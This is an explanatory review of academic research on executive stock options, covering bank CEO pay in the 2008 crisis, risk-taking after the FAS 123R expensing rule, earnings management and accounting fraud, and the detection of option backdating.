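Many people blamed bankers' pay for the 2008 financial crisis. According to Bhagat and Bolton (2011), they are right only if pay led to excessive risk-taking and the risks benefited executives at the expense of long-term shareholders.

*Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2011) compared banks by their chief executives' incentives. Banks whose chief executives received more option pay, or a larger share of their cash pay as bonuses, did no worse in the crisis. Banks whose chief executives' interests were more closely aligned with those of shareholders did no better, and some evidence suggested they did worse. Chief executives didn't reduce their shareholdings before or during the crisis, and the paper found no sign that they had hedged them. They lost enormous sums, which suggests they didn't know the risks were bad.

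Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) studied executives at Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, two investment banks that collapsed in 2008. As Bhagat and Bolton quote them, they said the way executives were paid made it a serious possibility that pay caused the risk-taking, but they did not claim to have proved it.

Much of the disagreement is about which gains and losses to count. An executive can sell shares every year and still hold as many as before, because new grants replace them. A large loss on the shares held in 2008 doesn't mean the executive lost money over the decade, and someone who had already made a fortune from earlier sales could risk the rest and still be rich. This weakens the argument based on executives' losses, but it doesn't explain why banks with more option pay did no worse.

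The comparison between banks has limits too. If most banks paid in ways that rewarded risk, differences in their option pay would be poor evidence of the effect of that shared system. Executives may also have served shareholders faithfully while taking too much risk for everyone else, which would fit the finding that closer alignment with shareholders didn't protect banks. Banks borrow most of what they invest, so Jensen and Meckling's argument about gambling with lenders' money applies to them. Shue and Townsend estimated that options had about twice as much effect on volatility in finance and high technology as elsewhere, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

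### More risk and excessive risk

A rise in volatility is excessive only if it makes the company worth less or imposes costs on others that outweigh the gain. Most of this research can't show whether a rise was excessive, because it measures risk and not value. Shue and Townsend didn't test whether the extra volatility helped or hurt shareholders.

The studies that do measure value have mixed results. In Low's study, executives with little vega reduced risk at shareholders' expense, so more options might have helped. In Sanders and Hambrick's study, companies that paid mostly in options had more big losses than big gains. These findings could both be right if some option pay corrects excessive caution and a lot of it encourages recklessness, but the samples aren't comparable enough to show how much is too much. Gormley and colleagues didn't measure value directly, but Gormley and Matsa had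 earlier found that share prices fell when exposed companies announced diversifying acquisitions. Executives with a higher vega made fewer of these acquisitions, so their options probably served shareholders in this respect.

Executives' risk-taking can also harm employees. *CEO risk taking equity incentives and workplace misconduct* (2025), published in *The Accounting Review*, reports more workplace misconduct, such as safety violations and breaches of labour law, at companies whose chief executives had a higher vega. The result held in regressions, in comparisons of matched companies and in a quasi-natural experiment. Higher vega was linked to misconduct through heavier workloads and lower discretionary spending, meaning spending that managers can cut at short notice. A manager who skimps on safety saves money now but risks accidents and fines later, and the share price may not reflect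 that risk for years.

Boards appear to know that high vega can encourage too much risk. Kubick, Robinson and Starks examined more than 16,000 company-years between 1998 and 2020 and found that when a chief executive's existing holdings had a high vega, the board tended to set longer vesting periods on new grants. Mays Business School's *Balancing Act* reports that this tendency was stronger where shareholders were in greater danger of extreme losses, and that boards shortened vesting in industries where regulatory risk fell after the 2016 US election. If having to wait longer to sell makes executives more careful, studies that compare high-vega and low-vega executives without accounting for vesting will understate how much risk the options alone would encourage.

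## What happened when companies had to count options as an expense?

The accounting rule that ended the dominance of options in chief executives' pay also gave economists a way to test whether options cause risk-taking. Before it took effect, American companies could choose between two ways of counting the cost of an option. The intrinsic-value method, which dated from 1972, recorded the share price on the day of the grant minus the strike price. When the two prices were equal, as with an at-the-money option, the recorded cost was zero, so the option never reduced reported profit. The fair-value method recorded the option's value, estimated with Black–Scholes or a similar formula.

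From 1995 the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes American accounting rules, recommended that companies expense options at fair value. But it let them keep the old method if they disclosed the fair value in a footnote, and almost all of them did. Under the old method, options with a strike price equal to the market price usually created no expense. *Changes in CEO Stock Option Grants* (Athanasakou, Ferreira and Goh, 2022) gives this as a major reason why boards nearly always set the strike price at the market price. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, investors complained that profits did not reflect the cost of options. FASB responded in December 2004 with FAS 123R, which made fair value compulsory. Companies whose financial year follows the calendar first applied it in 2006.

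### How the rule changed reported profit

Suppose a company makes $100 million a year before the cost of share awards. Each year it grants 500,000 at-the-money options, worth $40 each, on a $100 share. Accountants spread the cost of a grant over its vesting period, but a company that makes the same grant every year ends up recording the full $20 million annually. The board could instead grant 200,000 restricted shares, which are also worth $20 million. Ignoring tax, reported profit would be:

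| Yearly award | Old method | FAS 123R |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 at-the-money options | $100 million | $80 million |
| 200,000 restricted shares | $80 million | $80 million |

Under the old method, switching from restricted stock to options of the same value raised a company's reported profit by a quarter, an effect that FAS 123R removed. Carline and colleagues cite an estimate that the rule would cut companies' earnings by 5 to 86 percent and push some into a loss.

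Companies fought the rule even though it didn't change how much cash they earned and anyone who read the footnotes already knew what the options were worth. FASB received 6,536 comment letters, about 2,300 from Cisco Systems and its employees, according to *The Causal Effect of Option Pay on Corporate Risk Management* (Bakke, Mahmudi and colleagues, 2015). Rajgopal and Venkatachalam (2006) found that some companies also let existing options vest early to avoid recording the remaining cost as an expense.

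### Fewer options, but little change in risk

FAS 123R required companies to count options as an expense, which lowered their reported profit but didn't change what the options paid executives or how they were taxed. A board that cut options to protect its reported profit was therefore responding to the accounting rule, not to its company's growth prospects. If convex pay leads executives to take risks, the companies that cut options most should have become safer.

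Hayes, Lemmon and Qiu (2012) tested this prediction in *Stock Options and Managerial Incentives for Risk Taking*. Options' share of chief executives' pay fell by about 17 percentage points, and companies facing the largest accounting charges cut options most. Boards replaced them with bonuses, restricted stock and long-term incentive awards, so vega fell significantly while delta changed only modestly. But Hayes and colleagues found little matching decline in share-price volatility or in risky investment and borrowing.

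How much companies cut option grants was mostly unrelated to their research spending or growth prospects, although encouraging risk should be most valuable at companies with a lot of both. Hayes and colleagues concluded, convincingly, that the accounting advantage had been an important reason for granting options. But options granted for accounting reasons can still change how a chief executive behaves, so this doesn't settle whether options affect risk-taking. Whether their study can answer that question depends on whether they measured risk in the right place and whether pay really became less convex.

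### Moving into safer businesses

Carline and colleagues thought share-price volatility was the wrong measure. It responds to market swings and disclosure rules that managers don't control, and it is also an input to the formula for vega, so the two can move together for purely mathematical reasons.

They treated each company as a portfolio of businesses instead. For each industry, they combined the weekly share returns of companies that operate only in that industry. They weighted these industry returns by the share of a company's assets in each industry and calculated the volatility of the result. Suppose a company has half its assets in an industry with 50 percent volatility and half in one with 20 percent, and the two industries move in lockstep. Its portfolio risk is 35 percent. If it shifts to 20 percent of its assets in the riskier industry and 80 percent in the safer one, its portfolio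 risk falls to 26 percent, even if it spends the same amount.

At companies with a high option expense before the rule, average portfolio risk fell from 41.0 percent in 1999–2004 to 29.9 percent in 2006–2011. At the other companies it fell from 35.8 to 33.8 percent. After controlling for differences in size, profitability and so on, Carline and colleagues put the extra reduction at 8.3 percentage points, about a fifth of the earlier level. Systematic risk, the part that moves with broad stock-market trends, fell by 4.7 points, and idiosyncratic risk, the part specific to the company's mix of industries, fell by 7.0. (These don't add up to 8.3 because volatilities combine through their squares.)

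The exposed companies spent about as much on acquisitions, research and equipment as before. But they opened and closed lines of business more often, and were more likely to change their main one. This could explain why Hayes and colleagues saw so little, since total spending stays the same when a company switches from a risky project to a safe one of the same cost. Mao and Zhang similarly found that research spending held steady but the results became less risky.

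The risk measure uses each industry's recent returns, so a company's measured risk also falls when its industry becomes less volatile, even if the company does nothing. High-technology companies relied on options much more than others, and the years before the rule include the collapse of the dot-com boom, so some of the 8.3-point reduction could come from technology shares becoming less volatile. However, Carline and colleagues found no significant difference in trends between the two groups before the rule, and a shorter window from 2002 to 2008 gave similar results. A less volatile industry also wouldn't make companies open and close businesses more often. But when they measured each period against the year 2000, the reduction after the rule was only about 4 points, so the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction.

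They also argued that the move to safety hurt shareholders. Their evidence is Tobin's Q, a company's market value divided by the book value of its assets, which is high when investors expect growth. Using each industry's average Q, they found that the Q of the exposed companies' mix of businesses fell by 0.32 relative to the others, from about 3.0. When they compared exposed companies only with similar companies in the same industry, the gap in Q shrank to 0.14, while the reduction in risk barely changed, at 7.9 points. A lower Q shows that investors expected less growth from the industries these companies moved into, but it doesn't show that the particular investments were bad.

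### Hedging by oil and gas companies

An oil producer can reduce its risk in a day by selling next year's output at a fixed price, whereas restructuring a company takes years. If options discourage this kind of hedging, as Smith and Stulz's theory predicts, producers whose executives lost options should have hedged more.

Bakke and colleagues collected the hedging contracts of 42 American exploration companies from 2003 to 2006. The rule should not have affected 15 of them, because they had either granted their chief executives no options in 2003 and 2004 or voluntarily adopted fair value by 2002. Before the rule, companies hedged about 23 percent of their production. Afterwards, the affected companies increased that share by 27 percentage points more than the unaffected ones did, enough to raise it to about 50 percent. Their cash flow also became steadier. Delta rose by similar amounts in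 both groups, so the difference in hedging more likely came from the loss of vega.

Hedging rose more where vega had fallen further, and where the chief executive had earned less in salary and bonuses over the previous five years. Bakke and colleagues used those earnings to estimate roughly how much wealth the executives had outside the company, so the second result fits the theory that executives with little other wealth are the most cautious. Both patterns were statistically significant on only one of the two hedging measures.

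Because only 15 companies were available for comparison, the estimates depend a good deal on the method. In an earlier draft, Bakke and colleagues (2013) compared the affected companies with only one of the two unaffected groups, without other controls, and found an increase of 13.6 points. In the same draft, they ran tests similar to those of Hayes and colleagues on the oil and gas companies and also found no clear effect. The same companies could therefore look unchanged in their investment and borrowing while they were hedging much more.

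Chava and Purnanandam (2010) did find changes in financial policy. According to Bakke and colleagues' summary, chief executives with weaker risk-taking incentives after the rule borrowed less, held more cash and managed earnings more. Chava and Purnanandam compared 2001 with 2005, partly so that companies that had adopted fair value early would not blur the comparison, whereas Hayes and colleagues used all the years around the change. Carline and colleagues, however, found that exposed companies ran down their cash, probably to pay for restructuring. Cash holdings alone are a poor guide to risk-taking, because a cautious executive might save cash or spend it on buying a safer business.

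### Did pay really become less convex?

Share awards tied to performance could also create convexity. In 2008 the biotechnology company Amgen granted its chief executive, Kevin Sharer, shares that would vest according to the total return to shareholders over three years. He would receive 36,500 shares for a return of zero, 73,000 for 8 percent a year and 146,000 for 18 percent or more, with proportional amounts in between. An award like this can encourage some gambles and discourage others. A certain return of 8 percent would bring him 73,000 shares, while an even chance of zero or 16 percent would bring about 84,000 on average. If the gamble widened to a loss of 2 percent or a gain of 18 percent, the average would fall back to 73,000, because he would receive nothing after a loss.

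Bettis, Bizjak and colleagues (2016), in *Performance-Vesting Provisions in Executive Compensation*, estimated the vega of performance-vesting awards, meaning how much their value changes with stock volatility, across large American companies. The share of those companies granting such awards each year rose from 20 percent in 1998 to almost 70 percent in 2012. With these awards included, they found that pay was no less convex after the expensing rule than before, except in 2008. If they are right, Hayes and colleagues had no reason to expect risk to fall, and the fact that it didn't is not evidence against the view that options encourage risk-taking.

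The same finding raises a question about the other studies, because a drop in convexity can't explain more cautious behaviour if convexity didn't drop. When Carline and colleagues left out the observations with performance-vesting awards, their results hardly changed. In the oil and gas sample, only six affected companies granted such awards, and the awards were modest. Bettis and colleagues studied the 750 largest companies in each year, while Carline and colleagues included many smaller ones. Convexity could have held steady on average at the largest companies but fallen at companies that had relied heavily on options and didn't replace them with performance-vesting shares.

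### A rule that applied to everyone

FAS 123R affected every company at once, which Shue and Townsend saw as a weakness in using it as an experiment. Comparing companies that were more and less exposed to the rule only partly solves the problem, because heavy users of options differed from other companies in other ways that could affect the results. The collapse of technology shares had already made many of their options worthless, and the trade magazine CFO reported that companies were looking for other ways to keep executives both for that reason and because of the rule. A falling share price can itself change how much risk an executive takes.

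Companies that chose to adopt fair value early are a further complication because they may not be a neutral benchmark. Gormley and colleagues argued against using the rule as an experiment because of these companies. Bakke and colleagues included them in the comparison group, and Carline and colleagues found similar results after excluding them.

The hedging results and the changes in business mix suggest that some executives became more cautious because boards partly replaced their options with restricted stock. Lost convexity may not explain all of the extra caution, since restricted stock can also make a risk-averse executive more cautious. These boards had often granted options because they looked free, so the results may not apply to a company that chose options to encourage risk.

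It is much harder to say whether shareholders gained or lost. Bakke and colleagues drew no conclusion, partly because options may affect a company's value in ways unrelated to hedging. As an example, they cited earlier research linking executives' option holdings to earnings manipulation and accounting fraud. Mayberry, Park and Xu have since used the expensing rule to study that link.

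## Do stock options lead to earnings management and fraud?

Economists can observe swings in a company's share price or a rise in its debt, but executives try to hide manipulation of the accounts. Researchers can detect it only from signs in the accounts or when someone exposes it. Much of the disagreement over whether options lead to false accounts is about how reliable those signs are.

### Revenue that arrives too early

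Earnings management means using accounting choices or real business decisions to make reported profit higher or lower than it would otherwise be. It is possible partly because profit is not the same as cash. A company that sells on credit records the revenue now and receives the money later. A company that buys a machine pays for it now and spreads the cost over the years it uses the machine. Accruals are the gap between profit and cash flow that such entries create. Accruals usually make profit a better guide to how the business is doing, but managers have to estimate things like how many customers will fail to pay or how long a machine will last, and they can choose optimistic estimates.

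Suppose a software company signs $100 million of contracts every year, collects the cash when customers sign, and spends $80 million, so its true annual profit is $20 million. In December of the first year, the chief executive is short of a profit target, so she records $6 million of contracts that customers won't sign until January.

| $ million | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash flow | 20 | 20 |
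| Accruals | +6 | −6 |
| Reported profit | 26 | 14 |

The second year comes out $6 million short because the same contracts can't count twice. To report $26 million again, she has to bring forward $12 million from the third year, and then $18 million from the fourth to report it a third time. The amount she books early has to keep growing, or the reported figure will fall.

### Estimating what is normal

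A researcher with only the published accounts sees accruals of $6 million and has to decide whether they are normal for such a company. The usual tool is the Jones model, which dates from 1991. Bergstresser and Philippon (2006), in *CEO incentives and earnings management*, set out the modified version as:

Expected accruals = b₀ + b₁ × (1/A) + b₂ × (ΔREV − ΔREC) + b₃ × PPE

A is the company's total assets in the previous year. ΔREV is the change in sales, ΔREC the change in receivables (the money customers owe), and PPE the value of property, plant and equipment before depreciation. Dividing accruals and these three quantities by A makes large and small companies comparable. The researcher estimates the four coefficients from the accounts of many companies, then subtracts a company's expected accruals from its actual ones. The remainder is its discretionary accruals, the part that normal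 business doesn't explain.

The equation includes sales because customers normally owe a growing company more each year, and equipment because its depreciation lowers profit without using any cash. The modification deals with cases like the software company, whose sales and receivables both rose by $6 million. If the model predicts 10 cents of accruals for each extra dollar of sales, the original version would attribute $600,000 to normal growth and flag only $5.4 million. The modified version first subtracts the increase in receivables from the increase in sales, which leaves zero, so it flags the full $6 million.

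The modified Jones model would also flag an honest company that won new customers by giving them longer to pay. In Armstrong and colleagues' study of misreporting, discretionary accruals, the part the model can't explain, averaged 12.2 percent of assets, ignoring whether they raised or lowered profit. Only 3 percent of the same company-years led to a restatement for fraud or misrepresentation. Some manipulation is never discovered, but the wide gap suggests that most discretionary accruals come from ordinary business.

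### Restatements and enforcement releases

The other common measures depend on someone finding a problem. A company restates its accounts when it corrects figures it has already published. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) publishes an Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Release when it alleges accounting misconduct.

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses or confuses |
|---|---|---|
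| Discretionary accruals | Small and legal adjustments as well as large ones, at every company | Confuses unusual business with manipulation |
| Restatements | Specific figures that were wrong | Includes honest mistakes; misses companies that never correct their accounts |
| SEC releases | The most serious alleged cases | Misses whatever the SEC doesn't detect or lacks the staff to pursue |

Many restatements correct honest mistakes. Armstrong and colleagues found that 13 percent of the company-years in their sample were later restated, while only 3 percent involved fraud or misrepresentation. SEC releases are also hard to interpret, because a link between pay and enforcement could mean either that some kinds of pay lead to fraud or that the SEC looks harder at companies that pay that way.

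The measures also identify largely different companies. Armstrong, Jagolinzer and Larcker (2010), in *Chief Executive Officer Equity Incentives and Accounting Irregularities*, counted irregularities between 2001 and 2005 by the first year of the alleged misconduct. Restatements followed in 464 cases, shareholder lawsuits in 464 and SEC releases in 157. Only 13 company-years appeared on all three lists. Some of the mismatch must arise because plaintiffs and investigators dated the same misconduct differently, but the small overlap helps explain why studies with different measures reach different answers.

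### Studies that found a link

Bergstresser and Philippon studied accruals from 1994 to 2000, in 4,671 company-years at companies with assets below $1 billion and 4,199 at larger ones. They measured how much of a chief executive's pay would come from a 1 percent rise in the share price. An executive who earns $1.5 million in salary and bonus and would gain $500,000 from such a rise scores 25 percent, about the average.

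At the smaller companies, a score of 34.5 percent (the 75th percentile) rather than 8.3 percent (the 25th) was associated with accruals larger by about 2 percent of assets, after controls for size, age, growth prospects and industry. This is a sizable difference, since accruals at these companies averaged 8.9 percent of assets. At the larger companies, the same difference in score was associated with accruals larger by only about 0.4 percent of assets, against an average of 6.2 percent. The score counts shares as well as options, so these results can't show that options in particular were responsible.

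The timing of option exercises fits the suspicion better. In years when a company's accruals were in the top tenth, its chief executive exercised options worth an extra 0.022 percent of the company's market value, or $2.2 million at a $10 billion company. At Xerox, one of Bergstresser and Philippon's examples, the chief executive exercised more than $20 million of options while the company was overstating its profits, almost three times as much as in the previous five years. Under a settlement with the SEC, Xerox later cut its reported revenue for 1997–2001 by $2.1 billion and its profit by $1.4 billion.

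Burns and Kedia (2006), in *The Impact of Performance-Based Compensation on Misreporting*, studied restatements, which growth prospects are less likely to distort than accruals. Companies were more likely to restate when the chief executive's wealth depended more on the share price, and options accounted for this link. Burns and Kedia attributed it to the convexity of options, since an option holder loses less than a shareholder if investors discover the misreporting and the price collapses.

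*Why Do Corporate Managers Misstate Financial Statements?* (Efendi, Srivastava and Swanson, 2007) also linked restatements to options, but to how much the chief executive's options were already worth if exercised. Delta made no difference. This fits poorly with the convexity explanation, because options deep in the money have little vega. The link could also be partly a result of the misreporting, since inflating the share price puts options in the money.

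Zhang, Bartol and colleagues reported almost the reverse in *CEOs on the Edge*, which used a government database of restatements. Chief executives were more likely to manipulate earnings when they held more underwater options and fewer shares. They argued that executives count new options as part of their wealth, see underwater ones as a loss, and take risks to recover it.

### Studies that found none

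*Is There a Link between Executive Equity Incentives and Accounting Fraud?* (Erickson, Hanlon and Maydew, 2006) compared executives' equity incentives at companies the SEC had accused of accounting fraud between 1996 and 2003 with those at two groups of companies the SEC had not accused. It found no consistent link between incentives and accusations of fraud across several measures of incentives and many tests.

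Armstrong, Jagolinzer and Larcker reviewed ten such studies. Eight reported some positive link, but they disagreed about which kind of holding was responsible, even though many of them covered the same companies and years. Most of the studies, like that of Erickson and colleagues, started with companies that had an irregularity and matched them with similar companies that did not. The two groups might match in industry and size but could still differ in many other ways that affect pay.

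Armstrong, Jagolinzer and Larcker instead paired chief executives who had similar expected deltas but different actual ones. They estimated each executive's expected delta from the company's size, growth prospects and board, the executive's years in the job and other characteristics. They then checked which executive in each pair had more irregularities. If equity pay led to false accounts, the one with the higher actual delta should have had more.

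A comparison of 4,559 pairs of companies found no sign that stronger equity incentives led to more accounting problems. The study ranked companies on a five-step scale by delta, which measures how much an executive's wealth changes with the share price. Among pairs one step apart, 119 of the companies with the higher delta had a problem in the following year that led to a restatement, against 153 of those with the lower delta. Between the top two steps, the SEC alleged misconduct at 9 of the companies with the higher delta and 29 of the others. The study concluded that equity pay might, if anything, give executives a reason to report honestly.

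Some of these differences are sensitive to unmeasured traits. In one comparison, 31 companies with the higher delta had restatements, against 55 with the lower. That result would be doubtful if an unmeasured trait made one executive in each pair 1.37 times as likely as the other to have the lower delta. Tolerance for risk could easily have that effect.

The years studied matter too. Armstrong, Jagolinzer and Larcker rebuilt a sample like that of Erickson and colleagues. With the original method, they again found no link between equity incentives and fraud. With two others, including their own matching method, they found more SEC cases among chief executives with the strongest incentives. So equity pay may have been associated with fraud in the late 1990s but not between 2001 and 2005, when Congress began to require chief executives to sign their companies' accounts personally.

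### The argument over vega

That study matched only on delta, which in theory can make a risk-averse executive either more or less willing to misreport. Armstrong and colleagues (2013) therefore tested vega and delta together on 20,445 company-years from 1992 to 2009, using the average holdings of each company's five highest-paid executives.

On its own, delta predicted misreporting in ordinary regressions but not in matched samples, as the earlier studies had suggested, while vega predicted it in both. Delta's link to misreporting generally disappeared in tests that accounted for vega, probably because executives with a high delta usually have a high vega too.

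The effects were large. Moving from the lowest tenth of vega to the highest went with:

- discretionary accruals larger by 4.9 percent of assets under the modified Jones model, though by only 1.7 or 1.8 percent under two other models;
- a chance of a fraud-related restatement 3 percentage points higher, when the average was 3 percent;
- a chance of an SEC release 2 points higher, when the average was 2 percent.

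The link also held within companies over time, so it doesn't come only from lasting differences between companies. It came from the terms of the option grants rather than later movements in the share price, so inflated prices are less likely to explain it. But the same event, such as a burst of growth, can lead a board to change its grants and an executive to change the accounts.

*Risk-Taking Incentives and Earnings Management* (Mayberry, Park and Xu, 2021) raised this objection. Growth also makes investors react more strongly to a company's profits, so executives gain more by inflating them. Boards also rely on options when they find it hard to monitor executives, who are then less likely to be caught manipulating earnings. Finally, option pay may attract bolder people, who could be more willing to bend the rules however they are paid.

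Mayberry and colleagues first reproduced the earlier result. The link between vega and earnings management disappeared when they controlled for growth opportunities, monitoring or differences between years. It also disappeared in more recent data, and when they corrected the accrual models' tendency to flag companies with unusually good or bad performance. To address the third possibility, they used the rule that made companies expense options, which reduced option pay for cautious and bold executives alike. Again they found no link between risk-taking incentives and earnings management.

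This considerably weakens the case against vega but doesn't settle the question. Researchers often measure growth prospects by Tobin's Q or a similar ratio. If misreporting inflates the share price, it also raises that ratio, so controlling for growth could remove some of the effect of misreporting itself. Mayberry and colleagues also accepted that some forms of earnings management might respond to some forms of risk-taking incentive.

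Options may have led companies to manage earnings through real business decisions, which accrual models mostly miss. For example, a discount that pulls January's sales into December produces genuine sales. After the expensing rule, companies that had relied on options became 14 to 20 percent less likely to meet or beat analysts' profit forecasts than companies that had granted their chief executives no options or had already expensed them. The companies that had relied on options showed no sign of having used accruals to meet forecasts, but they did less to raise profit by selling assets or pushing sales. Several of their chief executives acknowledged in interviews that options had encouraged this behaviour. Options may therefore have affected the timing of companies' sales more than their accounting.

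### Which executives took part

Most of this research compares companies, but individuals commit fraud. If one of five top executives has unusual pay and falsifies the accounts, while the other four have ordinary pay, the average pay of the five will look close to normal.

Davidson (2022), in *Who did it matters*, looked at 1,805 executives individually. Those implicated in financial reporting fraud had significantly stronger equity incentives than either their colleagues who were not implicated or people in similar roles at companies without fraud. The colleagues who were not implicated had about the same incentives as executives elsewhere. These results held for both delta and vega.

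Davidson compares colleagues, so company-wide factors such as growth prospects or a weak board can't explain the result, which makes it harder to dismiss with the objections Mayberry and colleagues raised. The comparison can't rule out that bolder people negotiate for more equity, or that investigators are readier to name an executive who made a lot of money from the inflated share price, because the gain looks like a motive. The result also concerns fraud, which is rare and extreme, so it could be right even if options have little effect on routine earnings management.

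### Just clearing the bar

When a bonus or performance-vesting share depends on hitting a target, an executive about to narrowly miss it gains a lot from a small adjustment, while one far above or below it gains little.

If no company adjusted its results, about as many should just miss a target as just clear it. The research that Bergstresser and Philippon reviewed had already found too many companies with profits slightly above zero, the previous year's figure or analysts' forecasts, though some accountants have explained part of this without manipulation. In *Compensation Goals and Firm Performance*, Bennett, Bettis, Gopalan and Milbourn (2017) found that far more companies narrowly exceeded the goals in executives' pay contracts than narrowly missed them, especially when the goal concerned earnings and pay rose steeply around it. Companies that just cleared a goal for earnings per share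 also had higher abnormal accruals and spent less on research, so some of them probably met the goal by cutting work whose benefits would come later.

Bunching alone doesn't prove manipulation, because people also work harder when a target is close. *Reexamining and Refining Bonus-Induced Earnings Management* (Ma and Olson, 2026, unpublished draft) tries to separate manipulation from effort by looking at tax. In the third quarter, a company has to report its best estimate of its full-year tax rate, and tax is one of the last items that accountants settle. Suppose a company expects $100 million of profit before tax and has estimated a rate of 25 percent, which leaves $75 million. If the chief executive's bonus requires $76 million, the company can reach it by lowering the estimated rate to 24 percent, without selling anything more.

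Ma and Olson collected bonus terms by hand and used the third-quarter tax rate to work out what profit would have been without a late change in the rate. Chief executives whose companies would otherwise have fallen just short of the profit threshold for a bonus tended to report a lower tax rate in the fourth quarter. They did so almost entirely under plans that paid a lump sum at the threshold. There was little sign of the practice where the payout started from zero and rose gradually, and it fell sharply once the company had cleared the threshold. Companies that finished below the threshold tended to raise their tax expense instead, which could make the next year's target easier to reach.

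Equity incentives mainly explained the late changes at companies whose profit was already above the level that earned the maximum bonus. Below that level, the bonus mattered more. The sample is small and covers only plans based on standard after-tax profit, and genuine changes in a company's tax position add noise. But the contrast between the two kinds of plan suggests that the size of the jump in pay at the executive's current position matters most. A measure such as vega may miss this because it averages over all possible outcomes.

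The software company Computer Associates missed its targets and hid the shortfalls in the same way as in the example at the start of this section. Staff routinely kept the books open after a reporting period ended until revenue exceeded the company's goals, a practice known internally as the "35-day month". They backdated contracts and removed the time stamps from faxes that would have shown the real dates. Prosecutors described an accounting fraud of $2.2 billion. In 2006 a judge sentenced the former chief executive, Sanjay Kumar, to 12 years in prison, and the former general counsel later received two years.

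Kumar and two other top executives also had an award of free shares that depended on the share price staying above a set level. It vested in 1998 and was worth about $1 billion. An award like that gives executives a strong reason to avoid a disappointing quarter while the price is near the target. But the false dating continued after the shares vested, so the award can't be the whole explanation.

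## How were option grant dates falsified, and how was it discovered?

Staff at Computer Associates put false dates on sales contracts, and officials at many other companies did the same with option grants. An executive usually wants a high share price, but on the day of a grant she wants a low one, because the strike price normally equals that day's price. Backdating means recording a grant as made on an earlier day when the price was lower.

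### What a false date is worth

Suppose a board awards its chief executive 100,000 options today, when the share trades at $50, but the paperwork gives a date three weeks ago, when it traded at $40. If she could exercise them now, she would pay $4 million for shares worth $5 million, a gain of $1 million. If the share price is anywhere above $50 when she exercises, she makes $1 million more than she would have with an honest date. The options' Black–Scholes value rises by less, because she benefits from the lower strike price only if the share price ends up above it. With 30 percent volatility, 4 percent interest and seven years until exercise, the value rises from about $2.04 million to $2.45 million.

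The board could have given her the same benefit openly by setting the strike price at $40 or granting about 20 percent more options. *On the timing of CEO stock option awards* (Lie, 2004) gives a pay consultant's reasons why boards didn't. Past awards and industry norms often determine the number of options, the company's option plan limits it, and shareholders dislike dilution and discounts for executives. A false date avoided these constraints, but it usually required three further falsehoods.

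The first was in the accounts, where the company should have recorded the $1 million built-in gain as an expense even under the old accounting method. It treated the options as at-the-money, so it recorded no expense and overstated its profit. In 2003 the SEC accused the software company Peregrine Systems of doing this. Its option administrator looked back over the months between board meetings, picked the day with the lowest share price and declared it the grant date. According to the SEC's complaint, Peregrine understated its expenses by about $90 million.

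The second was in the company's tax returns. American law limited a company's deduction for a top executive's pay to $1 million a year unless the pay depended on performance. At-the-money options met that condition, but in-the-money options didn't. If the chief executive in the example exercises at $90, the company deducts $5 million instead of the $4 million an honest date would have given. Because her options were actually in the money when granted, the company may not be entitled to most of that deduction. She pays income tax on the extra $1 million, so if the company's deduction stands and both face the same tax rate, the government loses nothing.

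The third was to shareholders, who had often approved a plan that barred a strike price below the market price on the grant date. The company then told them it had followed the plan.

Backdating is lawful if the company's statements about the grant are true. Heron, Lie and Perry (2007), in *On the Use (and Abuse) of Stock Option Grants*, concluded that a company was unlikely to have problems if it accounted for the options as in the money, paid the right tax and followed its option plan. Some wrong dates came from carelessness, as when staff finished the paperwork weeks after the decision. Bickley and Shorter (2008), in *Stock Options*, a report for the US Congress, noted that an executive who profited from a false date might not have known about it.

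### A suspicious pattern in share prices

Economists noticed that share prices tended to do well after option grants long before they suspected that grant dates were being falsified. In *Good Timing* (1997), David Yermack examined 620 option awards made to chief executives between 1992 and 1994. He reported that the companies' shares beat the market by more than 2 percent on average over the 50 trading days after an award. He concluded that executives arranged to receive options shortly before good news, a practice now called spring-loading.

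Erik Lie, a finance professor at the University of Iowa, had been trying to show that option grants led executives to take more risk by borrowing more, but couldn't document it, according to the Wall Street Journal's profile of him, *Options Study Becomes Required Reading*. He then studied the timing of 5,977 option grants made between 1992 and 2002.

Lie classed awards as scheduled if they fell at about the same time each year, and as unscheduled if they didn't. In the 30 trading days before an unscheduled award, the company's shares did about 3 percent worse than expected. They did 2 percent better than expected in the 10 days after it, and almost another 2 percent in the next 20. The pattern grew stronger over the years, and was much weaker around scheduled awards.

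Hindsight easily explains why share prices would fall before grant dates and rise after them. If someone looks back over a month and picks the day with the lowest price, the price will have fallen before that day and risen after it. Good timing could in principle produce the same pattern, but only if executives were remarkably good at it.

Lie had used a standard model to predict each share's return from market-wide movements, then subtracted that prediction to measure how the share did against expectations. The strongest clue to backdating was that the predicted returns were also unusually low before unscheduled awards and unusually high afterwards. A chief executive may know that her company is about to announce a big contract, but she is much less likely to know that the whole market will rise next week. Someone who picks the date later doesn't need to predict the market, because the company's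 lowest day is often a low day for the market too.

To check that this wasn't a calendar effect, Lie matched each award with five randomly chosen days for the same company in the surrounding months. Unscheduled awards were significantly more likely on dates with low market-driven returns just before them and high ones just after. He concluded that companies must have set at least some dates retroactively, unless executives had an extraordinary ability to forecast the market. He allowed that they might have some forecasting ability, since earlier research suggested that insiders could predict the market over longer periods. His method worked only on large samples and couldn't show which companies had backdated awards.

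### A reporting deadline as a test

A change in the law allowed a sharper test of whether executives were backdating. They had often been able to wait until 45 days after the end of the company's financial year to report an option grant, which gave them plenty of time to choose a date. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which Congress passed after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, cut the deadline to two business days after the grant, starting on 29 August 2002. The pattern should shrink if executives were backdating, because they would have only two days to look back over, but change little if they were forecasting prices or timing news.

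In *Does backdating explain the stock price pattern around executive stock option grants?*, Heron and Lie (2006) found that the pattern shrank by about 80 percent after the reporting deadline took effect. Some executives reported late, so they could also compare grants by how long the executive had waited to report. The table shows how far share prices departed on average from what market movements predicted, for unscheduled grants to chief executives.

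| Grants | 30 trading days up to the grant | 30 trading days after |
|---|---|---|
| Larger companies, before the rule | −5.6% | +3.7% |
| Larger companies, after the rule | −1.0% | +1.0% |
| All companies after the rule, reported within 1 trading day | −0.4% | +0.3% |
| Reported after 2 days | −1.2% | +1.9% |
| Reported after 3 days | −1.8% | +2.6% |
| Reported after more than 3 days | −3.1% | +7.3% |

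Stock price movements around grants reported within a day are indistinguishable from zero. For grants reported after two days, the significant movements were mostly on the grant day and in the next few days, which is about as far back as anyone could have backdated the grant.

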